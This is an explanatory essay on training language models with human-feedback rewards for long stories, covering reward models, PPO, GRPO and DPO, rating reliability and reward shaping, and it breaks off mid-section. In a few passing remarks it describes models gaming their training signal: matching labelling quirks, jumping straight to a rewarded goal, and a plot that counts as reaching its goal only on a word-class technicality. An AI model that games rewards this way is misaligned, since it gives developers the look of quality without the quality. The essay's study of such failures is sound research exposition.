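# Training language models to write long texts that people rate highly, and what the ratings trade away

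## How a language model is trained on human ratings

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model, and everything they do to it afterwards is called post-training. In one part of post-training, called preference training, readers compare texts that the model has written, and developers adjust the model so that it writes more of what the readers preferred. Preference training that uses a reward learned from people's judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

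The method began with a 2017 experiment that used people's choices between clips of play to train agents on Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to language models, including for the task of continuing passages from books. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard three-stage recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Researchers now use the same method for long-form text, meaning stories and other texts of several paragraphs or more, whose quality depends on how the parts fit together. This training raises a single score, and may do so at the expense of other things readers value or by making a model's stories more alike.

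### From a prompt to a score

A base model given the prompt "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter for someone long dead" may well respond with more writing prompts, because such lines often appear in lists of prompts on the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about Germany and Italy.

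Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to predict the answers, token by token. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples. After SFT, the model responds to the lighthouse prompt with a story. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as imitation, in which the model copies behaviour that people find desirable and nobody has to spell out what makes it desirable. RLHF tries to infer the objective behind people's judgements and then trains the model on it. It is very hard to write down objective criteria for humour, the paper's example, and the same is true of a good story.

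Next the SFT model writes several lighthouse stories, which differ because the model picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities. A reader chooses the better of two stories. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two texts for the same prompt and a label for the winner. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four continuations, because people in early experiments could not give consistent fine-grained scores. People still often disagreed about which continuation was best. On sentiment and on one summarisation task, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On sentiment, they agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time.

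The preference pairs then train a reward model, which stands in, imperfectly, for a human rater. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a story together. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that story A beats story B as

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

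Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A should win 69% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reader's choice. When the difference is 0.8, the loss is 0.37 if the reader chose A and 1.17 if the reader chose B. Training therefore changes the scores more when the reward model gave the reader's choice a low probability.

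The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this more generally: two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't justify ranking a lighthouse story that scores 1.2 above a heist story that scores 0.4 if the two were written for different prompts. The formula also can't distinguish indifferent readers from divided ones. A and B get equal fitted scores if every reader finds them equally good, but also if half the readers love A and the other half love B.

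### What the training maximises

In the last stage the text-writing model is called the policy. It writes stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is a story that the policy π writes for it, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started, normally the SFT model.

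The expected reward E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts x and the stories y that the policy writes for them. A policy can raise it by writing better stories or by writing its best-scoring kind of story more often.

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's stories, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β determines how strongly the reward is reduced for this divergence. With β at 0.1, a story that has become twice as likely as it was under the starting model loses 0.07 points of reward, and one that has become a thousand times as likely loses 0.69.

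Ziegler and colleagues use this KL penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and to preserve some randomness. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic while the raters judged style. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty maintains diversity and prevents mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few kinds of text, though how much diversity it preserves depends on β and on the form of the objective's solution. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as the field turned to training on reasoning problems, and that many such projects switch them off. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a very small β of 0.0005 did slightly better than no penalty in its story experiment.

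### Three training algorithms, and selection without training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early RLHF. The policy writes a batch of stories and the reward model scores each of them. A separate value model predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward the story received and the value model's prediction is that token's advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the size of each update, PPO compares a token's new probability with its probability when the story was written. Once the ratio has moved past a limit in the favoured direction (1.2, say, for a token with a positive advantage), that token stops contributing to the update. A drawback of PPO is that it requires four large networks: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and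 the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value model. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's scores supply the baseline. Each story's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four lighthouse stories score 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. The mean is 0.4, and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. Every token of the best story gets the same upward push, and the story at the mean gets none. Because of the division, four stories of almost equal quality produce advantages as large as four very unequal ones, so small errors in the scores can cause large updates. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) adapts GRPO to a reward model that compares stories in pairs. Its version picks one story from the group at random, gives it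 a reward of zero and scores the others against it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new stories generated during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above implies a fixed relation between a reward function and its best policy, so β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) can replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the preferred story and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO.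 Sentiment, summaries and chat replies are short tasks, and it's not clear that either result holds for stories.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can still write everything it could before. The model writes n stories for the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If n is 16, the model writes sixteen stories for every request. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring stories, the procedure becomes a form of training known as rejection sampling.

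### What length changes

Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuations of 24 tokens, while a 1,500-word story is roughly 2,000 tokens and still gets one score. That score combines the opening, dialogue, order of events and ending without showing how each affected it. In GRPO, a weak last page lowers the probability of the whole story, including a good first page. PPO's value model could in principle distinguish the two pages, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that usually only the last token receives a reward, which makes the value model hard to train.

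The KL penalty grows with length as well, because the logarithm for a whole story is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If the policy makes each token of a story 1% more likely, the sum is about 0.24 for 24 tokens and about 20 for 2,000. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02 points for the short text and 2 points for the long one, which is more than most of the gaps between scores in the examples above. A value of β that suits short replies may therefore allow a story-writing model to change very little. Long texts also reach the generation limit more often. Lambert notes that a reward model gives unpredictable scores to text that breaks off, and that a common remedy is to score only finished texts and penalise the rest. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* uses a separate reward for stories that meet the length requirement and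 finish with a set end marker.

Long texts also take raters much more time to compare. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on style from 5,000 comparisons, for which raters read fewer than half a million tokens of continuation. The same number of comparisons between two 1,000-word stories would require reading 10 million words, which takes about 670 hours at 250 words a minute. They showed four options at once so that the rater read the prompt only once, but this saves little time when the prompt is one sentence and the stories fill pages.

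A story prompt also has no single correct answer. A very large number of lighthouse stories would be acceptable, with different plots, tones and endings. When a reader prefers one story to another, the rejected story may be bad or just less to that reader's taste, but training makes the model less likely to produce it in either case.

### Who rates, and at which stage

People can supply the training signal by choosing between stories before or during training, and they can judge the result by comparing the trained model's stories with another model's. Researchers usually summarize these comparisons with the win rate, the share in which readers prefer one model's text. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that the people who judge may differ from those whose choices trained the reward model, in which case the model has to satisfy tastes that its training data did not reflect.

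Ziegler and colleagues used the same labelling company for their training labels and their final judgements. The trained model beat the untuned one in 88% of comparisons on positive sentiment and 86% on vivid description. They called this kind of test "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to match these raters' choices, but not whether those choices capture what matters. A model can also score well by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

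An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts, can replace human raters in training or testing. Lambert recounts that researchers first used such judges to evaluate chat models and later to create preference data as well. A study may therefore train on a language model's preferences and test with human ratings, do the reverse, or use no human ratings at all. All of these are sometimes loosely called RLHF. The reward can also come from computed scores instead of preferences. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* combines such scores for style, content and completeness.

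The source of the reward affects what a model writes, even when two rewards are meant to measure the same quality. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on people's choices of the more positive continuation, and another on a classifier of how positive a text is, built from Amazon product reviews. People preferred the first model's texts 77% of the time, though the comparison favours that model because the judges came from the same pool as the people whose choices trained it.

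### Two senses of diversity

Diversity means how much a model's texts differ from one another, and it has two senses that call for different samples.

Diversity for one prompt is how much a model's answers to the same request differ. A researcher can measure it by having the model write ten stories from the same lighthouse prompt, converting each into a list of numbers with an embedding model (a network that gives similar numbers to texts of similar meaning), and averaging the distance between the lists over all 45 pairs. A low average means that a user who asks again gets much the same story.

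To measure diversity across prompts, researchers take one of the model's stories for each of several hundred prompts, pool them, and divide the number of different three-word sequences by the total number. A low ratio means that the same phrases recur whatever the request. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so a fair comparison between models requires the same prompts and stories cut to the same length.

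A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might write nearly the same lighthouse story every time and nearly the same heist story every time, though the lighthouse and heist stories have little in common. Or it might vary its plots for each prompt but end story after story with the same consoling sunrise. Someone who reads one story will not notice the repetition, and neither will a rater who compares two stories and picks the better one. The training objective has no term for this repetition either, since both the reward and the KL penalty apply to one prompt at a time.

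## What people are asked to rate in a story, and how the ratings relate

Readers can give a story one overall score, or separate scores for properties such as grammar, surprise and the order of events. Separate scores let researchers see which properties rise and fall together. If coherent stories are usually engaging too, developers have some reason to expect that training a model for coherence will also make its stories more engaging. But the correlation describes only the stories people rated, and training can lead a model to write stories unlike any of them.

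### The questions

Purdy, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Generated Story Quality with Quantitative Measures*, wanted a cheap substitute for human raters, and first studied what human raters respond to. They took three six-sentence plot summaries and made eight damaged versions of each, with a light and a heavy version of four kinds of damage: grammatical errors, shuffled events, nouns swapped for unrelated ones ("store" became "volcano"), and simplified or redundant clauses. Each of 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, read one of the 27 original and damaged stories.

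The workers then rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Five were about features of the text: the grammar is correct, the events come in a plausible order, the sentences make sense given the ones around them, the story avoids repetition, and the language is interesting. The other two were that the story is enjoyable and that it is high quality. The statements about repetition and interesting language together cover what Purdy and colleagues call narrative productivity, a general measure of how complex the language is. The researchers found this hard to ask about in a single question.

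Six sentences leave little room for characters or an ending. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, worked with longer stories, and objected that most researchers used only two or three criteria, many of which overlapped. They drew on social science research about good stories and settled on six:

- relevance: how well the story matches its prompt
- coherence: how much the story makes sense
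- empathy: how well the reader understood the characters' emotions
- surprise: how surprising the ending was
- engagement: how much the reader engaged with the story
- complexity: how elaborate the story is

The same word can mean different things in different studies. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, a survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin (2024) call vague and inconsistent definitions a long-standing problem. They define coherence as how logically a story's sentences and plots are organised and connected, which covers both plausible order and local fit, two qualities that Purdy and colleagues asked about separately. Their criteria also include diversity, which a rating of a single story can't capture. They consider character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise the criteria that depend most on personal taste.

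### Event order, causes and coherence

Much of a story's coherence comes from cause and effect. For example, Jane orders food, so the food arrives, so she eats it. Purdy and colleagues wanted to measure this automatically, but nobody could reliably identify causes in arbitrary text, so they measured two things that are easier to observe.

One was the order of events. Causes come before their effects, so a story whose events follow a familiar order probably gets cause and effect right too. In their example, Jane orders food, texts a friend and eats her meal. She could text at almost any point, but eating before ordering would be odd. To learn which orders are usual, they used a neural network to pick the two most important sentences from each plot summary in a large collection, then recorded which sentence's main verb came first. A story's score is the share of its verb pairs that appear in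 a recorded order, counting only pairs for which the collection supplied both verbs.

The other was local fit, which they computed as the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences. Their example is a romance about two school friends who meet again after many years. "Slowly, they start to fall in love" fits, while "Slowly, they develop a gambling addiction" has no connection to what came before.

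Both measures can miss incoherence. A story might keep to one subject and a familiar sequence of events while a character who died on the first page is alive on the third. The order measure can also penalise good storytelling. A story may open with a funeral and then go back to the quarrel and the killing that led to it. Readers can follow this, and the funeral gives them a reason to care about the quarrel. Detective fiction depends on this kind of reordering. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) describes the genre as two stories in one, the crime and the investigation. The reader learns about the crime last, even though it happens first.

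A program that counts verb pairs in their usual order would give the funeral story a lower score. A human rater judging whether the order is plausible wouldn't have to, since stories can plausibly use flashbacks. Purdy and colleagues' data don't show how raters treat flashbacks, because the shuffled versions moved events at random, without a phrase such as "three years earlier" to guide the reader.

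### How far raters agree

Chhun and colleagues took 96 prompts and collected one story by a person and one by each of ten computer systems for every prompt, 1,056 stories in total. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on the six criteria.

In one prompt, people in the afterlife must fight every creature they killed, and the reader is a former exterminator. The three workers gave the human-written story 5, 2 and 4 for coherence and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. To measure disagreement across the whole collection, Chhun and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between stories rather than from differences between raters or chance. They calculated it for the average of three ratings. The last column shows the reliability of a single rater, calculated from their figures with the Spearman-Brown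 formula.

| Criterion | Average of three raters | 95% interval | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.30 |

These figures are low. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 30 raters per story for coherence or surprise, and nine or ten for complexity. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the criteria, but if anything, the workers agreed more about engagement than about coherence. This gives no support to the idea that coherence is fairly objective and engagement a matter of taste.

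Some of the disagreement may come from the raters' working conditions. Chhun and colleagues paid workers $0.28 per story and expected each to take 90 to 120 seconds. Karpinska and colleagues had warned in 2021 that Mechanical Turk workers, unlike English teachers, failed to tell machine-written stories from human ones, even when only well-qualified workers were admitted. The workers judged better when they could see a human-written text alongside. Chhun and colleagues therefore showed the human story for the same prompt with every machine-written one. They also restricted the task to workers in five English-speaking countries who held a special qualification, asked them to name the first character mentioned, and threw out judgements made in under 30 seconds. But the second story added reading time, and even one story could take longer than expected. Stories in the source collection average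 735 tokens, according to Yang and Jin, and one that long takes more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

A low intraclass correlation can mean that the raters were careless or that they had different tastes. The difference matters for training because more careful raters would reduce only the disagreement that comes from carelessness.

### Which ratings rise together

Purdy and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the workers' answers about the five features with their answers about quality and enjoyment. This correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

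| Statement | Correlation with quality | Correlation with enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences make sense in context | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Interesting language | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Plausible order of events | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Correct grammar | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Avoids repetition | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Local fit has the strongest link with both judged quality and enjoyment. Grammar is linked much more strongly to quality than to enjoyment, while the order of events matters about equally for the two. Purdy and colleagues suspect that repetition scored low because a six-sentence story has little room for it, and that it would do more harm in a story of 600 sentences.

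The table doesn't reliably show what makes a story good. The researchers had deliberately damaged most of the stories, some badly, so the ratings covered a wider range of faults than a competent writer would produce. The same worker also gave all seven answers about a given story. Generous workers tend to give high marks for everything and harsh ones low marks, and this alone produces positive correlations.

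Chhun and colleagues averaged their three workers' scores and compared stories written for the same prompt, excluding those written by humans. They used Kendall's correlation, which depends on how often two criteria put a pair of stories in the same order. The correlations between criteria averaged 0.41, ranging from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement. Leaving ties aside, this means the more coherent of two stories is also the more engaging one about 80% of the time, while the more relevant one is also the more surprising 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Relevance correlated only weakly with the other criteria, which makes sense, since an excellent story can ignore its prompt.

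Every correlation was positive, including the one between coherence and surprise. Chhun and colleagues concluded from the moderate to weak values that the six criteria measure distinct aspects of a story. Their reliability figures make this less certain, because random error in two sets of ratings limits how strongly they can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.29 and 0.46, coherence and engagement could reach a correlation of only about 0.37 (the square root of the product) if each rater's errors on the two criteria were unrelated. The observed value was 0.62, even though it was calculated with Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower numbers than the ordinary correlation to which this limit applies. So the errors must have been related. Workers probably formed a general impression of a story and let it influence all six scores. For example, the second of the three workers who read the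 exterminator story gave it a 2 or a 3 on every criterion.

A change in one rating may not reflect a change in the quality it is meant to measure. For example, if readers rate a trained model's stories as more coherent than before, the stories may hold together better, or the readers may have liked them more for some other reason and rated coherence higher too.

The positive correlations may also reflect how weak the systems were. The best of the ten were two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which between them had the highest machine scores on all six criteria. A system called HINT came last on five. The human stories scored higher than every system on all six criteria, averaging 4.43 for coherence and 3.15 for surprise, while the highest machine averages were 3.31 and 2.22. When some writers are better overall than others, all the scores rise together, which can hide a conflict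 between two qualities that would appear among writers of similar skill.

### Surprise against coherence

Wagner and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a conflict. They work it out for detective stories, where coherence means only that the clues point to the culprit. They represent a reader as a set of probabilities over the suspects, which changes with each paragraph. The reader's ignorance at any point is the average of −log₂ p over the stories the writer might produce, where p is the probability the reader gives to the actual culprit. With four suspects and no clues, p is 25% and the ignorance is 2 bits.

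Now compare an ordinary reader with an ideal one who draws every conclusion that the clues allow. The coherence of the stories, C, is the amount by which the clues have reduced the ideal reader's ignorance below 2 bits. The surprise, S, is the amount by which the ordinary reader's ignorance has risen above 2 bits. It is positive only if the stories have misled that reader, who would now do better by guessing at random. Adding the two gives

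S + C = (ordinary reader's ignorance) − (ideal reader's ignorance).

Suppose that just before the revelation the ideal reader gives the culprit 80%, and the ordinary reader, who suspects someone else, gives the culprit 5%. Their ignorance is then 0.32 and 4.32 bits, respectively. Coherence is 1.68 bits and surprise is 2.32 bits, which add up to the 4-bit gap between the readers. If that gap stays the same, each extra bit of surprise reduces coherence by one bit. If the ordinary reader reasons as well as the ideal one, the gap is zero, and clues that are at all useful can't mislead that reader. Wagner and colleagues prove that the sum of surprise and coherence can't exceed the gap.

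They add that the problem gets harder as a story gets longer, because either the clues must carry so little information that the plot seems to make no progress, or the misdirection must become stronger.

Readers nevertheless enjoy stories that are both surprising and coherent. Wagner and colleagues explain that the same reader can be surprised by an ending and then, looking back, see that it fits. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, readers trust the narrator, a doctor, and come to suspect the victim's stepson. When Poirot exposes the doctor, readers realize that details such as a moved chair and a dictaphone were evidence all along. A writer can therefore achieve both surprise and coherence, but only by planning how the reader's view of the clues will change. Otherwise, the ending may seem unprepared, or everyone may guess the culprit early.

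Wagner and colleagues had 20 people read detective stories paragraph by paragraph, guess the culprit after each one, and rate the finished story from 1 to 5. Language models had written 54 of the stories, each in 25 paragraphs, with average lengths between about 1,100 and 6,700 words depending on the model. The other 11 were by Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. The readers produced about 360 sets of ratings, with these Spearman correlations:

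| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Surprise and coherence | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Surprise and fairness | −0.13 |
| Surprise and enjoyability | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Coherence and fairness | 0.65 |
| Coherence and enjoyability | 0.71 |
| Fairness and enjoyability | 0.62 |

Fairness here means the reader could have worked out the culprit from the clues. Wagner and colleagues consider the figures of −0.13 and 0.65 consistent with their argument. The correlation of −0.13 is very small, though, and accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the rankings. Because 20 people supplied all the ratings, the usual significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The direct comparison between surprise and coherence shows no relation.

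The larger correlations are partly due to combining human and model stories. The stories by Christie and Doyle averaged 4.39 for coherence and 4.21 for enjoyability, against 2.99 and 2.65 for the models' stories, and this difference alone would make the two ratings rise together. Surprise ratings hardly differed (3.32 and 3.44). Wagner and colleagues suggest that both clever misdirection and incoherence may surprise readers. If so, a high surprise rating could reflect either one, which would explain why surprise correlates with so little. Christie's stories scored higher than Doyle's on both surprise (3.70 against 3.09) and coherence (4.51 against 4.21), which is consistent with a skilled writer being able to achieve both, but the readers saw only five of her stories and six of his.

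The researchers also computed surprise and coherence without using ratings. For surprise, they prompted a language model to take every clue at face value and counted how often it named the wrong suspect. For coherence, they stopped each story at several points, had the model that wrote it generate new continuations, and checked how often the most frequently named culprit was the right one. Across 100 model-written stories, the correlation between surprise and coherence was −0.10, which was not significant. When they measured coherence by how often human readers guessed correctly, the correlation was −0.38 over 36 stories, which was significant. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a clue that misleads both the language model and the readers raises surprise and lowers coherence. The computed coherence score also rises when a model repeats itself across stories.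 In nine of the ten stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the culprit had the same name, which makes the ending easy to predict without any clues.

The argument explains why it is hard to write a story that is both surprising and coherent, but readers' ratings so far don't show that surprising stories are less coherent.

### Creativity against enjoyment

Surprise is one part of what people mean by creativity, and a story can strike readers as creative without giving them pleasure. At a Japanese conference in March 2026, Sathya, Huang and Cheng, in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, presented an experiment on this difference, which had not gone through peer review. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories of 350 to 450 words, on three topics in four tones: surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical. Each of 115 readers in North America and the UK read one story and immediately rated its creativity and how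 much they enjoyed it. The readers then scored 11 features, which the researchers grouped into four components:

- novelty: fresh vocabulary, unusual plot and surprise
- resonance: emotional impact, empathy and provoking thought
- value: engagement, style and logical coherence
- adherence: keeping to the topic and the tone

Finally, the readers rated creativity a second time.

Ratings for creativity and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.76). But sixteen readers gave high marks for creativity and low marks for enjoyment, while only four did the reverse.

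Sathya and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each component contributed to the two ratings when the others stayed fixed. Novelty had a weight of 0.31 for creativity and −0.03 for enjoyment, which suggests that readers found newer stories more creative but didn't enjoy them more. Resonance had the largest weight for both ratings, 0.42 for creativity and 0.51 for enjoyment. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own summary, in which creativity depends mainly on novelty. Their separate analysis of individual features also gives different numbers in different parts of the paper, such as a weight for fresh vocabulary in creativity of 0.44 in one place and 0.18 in another. In all versions, novelty counts for more in judgements of creativity than in enjoyment, but it's safest not to conclude more than that.

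When the researchers asked the model for novelty by requesting a surreal tone, its stories scored highest on novelty, at 5.29 out of 7, but only 4.16 on resonance. The melancholic stories scored 4.59 on novelty and 5.03 on resonance. Each tone had only three stories, so one unusual story could account for much of this difference. Sathya and colleagues also state that a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, raised creativity and reduced enjoyment. They describe no experiment that tested this, and their stories used the default settings.

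The timing of a question may also matter. Some readers raised their creativity score after going through the 11 features. These readers had enjoyed their story less than those who kept their first score (3.25 against 4.74). They had rated its novelty about the same as the other readers did, but its resonance, value and adherence lower. Asking people to analyse a story seems to be able to lead them to rate it as more creative, even if they didn't much like it.

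### Whose ratings count

Mechanical Turk workers supplied the ratings for two of these studies, and other readers might have judged differently. Some studies find that readers prefer stories by AI to stories by people, and others find the opposite. To examine this disagreement, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of ratings by 101 readers in all, including the collection of Chhun and colleagues. Across the other four, the share of comparisons in which readers favoured the AI text varied greatly.

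| Readers | AI writer | Human writers | Readers favoured AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | BART-large, fine-tuned | average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | 12 language models | writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | GPT-4 | the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | authors from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

The first and third collections contain film synopses, and the other two contain short stories. The last row comes from a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. For each of 12 one-sentence plots, they took one *New Yorker* story and had each of the three models write one. Three experts, including creative writing professors and literary agents, then judged every story by answering 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a psychological test of creative thinking. The human stories received far more passing answers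 than the models' stories did.

Experts may see faults that lay readers miss, but the table isn't enough to establish this. The business students compared AI texts with the work of average writers, while the critics compared them with that of professionals. No text appears in more than one row, so the quality of the human writing could explain much of the difference. The AI models are also several generations old.

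Marco and colleagues looked for differences in taste more directly. They measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the model relied on. They then sorted the readers into two groups using only these records. Most of the lay readers ended up in one group and most of the experts in the other, with the literature students divided between them.

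The lay group responded mainly to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses they often preferred had longer sentences and more varied words, yet scored as easier to read. The expert group responded more to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion. The human stories they favoured were less cheerful on average and had larger swings of mood. These profiles also depend on which texts each group read, since a feature that barely varies within a collection can't help predict choices.

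Researchers usually average ratings, which treats disagreement between readers as error around a common standard. Marco and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement reflects real differences in what people value. If they are right, some of the low agreement among the Mechanical Turk workers came from differences in taste, and a model trained on averaged ratings will follow whichever taste is more common among the raters. The choice of raters could even reverse which way a model is trained on some features. The human stories that experts preferred had neighbouring sentences that were less similar in meaning than those in the AI stories. A program that scores local fit by this similarity, as Purdy and colleagues' does, would therefore favour the stories the experts liked less.

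## Training stories on computed rewards for event order and plot

If a program computes the reward from the text, developers don't need readers to rate stories until training is over. A rise in the ratings then can't come from the model having learned those particular readers' tastes, as it could in Ziegler and colleagues' test. But readers may not notice or care about what the program measures.

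### A reward for verbs that lead to the ending

In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) wanted a model to write plots that reach a chosen ending, such as a marriage. They started with a small neural network that predicts each plot event from the previous one. Plots written this way tend to wander because nothing in the model represents where the story is going.

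The researchers first reduced every sentence of their training stories to one or more events. Each event has a subject, a verb, an object and one other important noun, though the last two can be empty. They replaced most nouns with a broader category from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and each verb with its class in VerbNet, a database that groups similar verbs. Stories share events in this form much more often than they share sentences. The stories were film plot summaries, which varied so much that patterns were hard to find. The researchers therefore sorted them into 100 groups by topic and used one group whose plots resembled soap operas.

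They chose two goals, the verb class for marrying and the class for admiring, which covers falling in love. A reward given only at the goal would teach the model little, because most plots never get there. Tambwekar and colleagues used reward shaping instead, which gives a reward at every step for apparent progress. For each verb v and goal verb g, they calculated two numbers from the training stories:

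r₁(v) = log Σ (l − d)

r₂(v) = log (k / N)

The sum in r₁ runs over the stories in which v comes before g. For each story, l is its length in events and d is the number of events between the two verbs. Suppose "meet" precedes "marry" in three stories of 8, 10 and 6 events, at distances of 2, 3 and 1. The sum is 6 + 7 + 5 = 18, and its logarithm is 2.9. If "leave" precedes "marry" in two stories of 8 and 10 events, at distances of 6 and 8, the sum is 4 and its logarithm is 1.4. So r₁ is higher for verbs that come shortly before the goal and for verbs that precede it in many stories. In r₂, N is the number of times v occurs anywhere, and k is the number of times it occurs before the goal.

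The reward is R(v) = α · r₁(v) · r₂(v), where α is a constant that normalises the scores. The formula doesn't work as written, because r₂ is the logarithm of a share and so is never above zero. Multiplying by it would give verbs close to the goal a lower reward than distant ones. A negative α would correct this, but verbs with a higher r₂ would then get a lower reward. The researchers presumably rescaled both numbers to be positive before multiplying them.

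A model that earns more for verbs near the goal may simply jump to the goal. To prevent this, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs into ordered groups by reward. During training, the model had to take its next verb from the group one step closer to the goal than the current verb's group, and could fill the other three slots freely. The update then changed the model's parameters in the direction

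R(v) · ∇ log P(next event | current event),

where the gradient ∇ points towards parameters that make the chosen event more likely. An event whose verb has a high reward gets a larger push. This is a simpler algorithm than PPO or GRPO, with no value model, no group of competing stories and no KL penalty.

| Goal | Model | Plots reaching the goal | Perplexity | Average length in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
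| Admire | Before reward training | 35.5% | 48.1 | 7.1 |
| Admire | Reward, any verb allowed | 15.8% | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Admire | Reward with verb groups | 94.3% | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Marry | Before reward training | 39.9% | 48.1 | 6.9 |
| Marry | Reward, any verb allowed | 24.1% | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Marry | Reward with verb groups | 93.4% | 7.1 | 5.8 |

Without the verb groups, reward training made the model less likely to reach the goal than it was before training. Tambwekar and colleagues explain that this version rarely produced a verb from the next group by chance, so its rewards were usually low.

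Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about text it hasn't seen, and a value of 48 is equivalent to choosing among 48 equally likely options. Perplexity fell sharply in both trained versions. The researchers attribute this to a reward built from the verb patterns of the same stories, but the trained versions also had 200 more passes through the data than the starting model. Low perplexity didn't mean better control, since the version with the lowest perplexity was the worst at reaching its goal.

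### Which ratings improved

Readers can't easily judge a list of word categories, so Tambwekar and colleagues taught 26 people to turn events into short sentences without improving the plot. They translated five plots from the model with verb groups, five from the starting model and three from the film summaries. One of the trained model's plots begins with a cousin's death, continues with a trip to Hawaii and a robbery, and ends with some people adoring a party. This plot counts as reaching its goal because "adore" belongs to the admire class.

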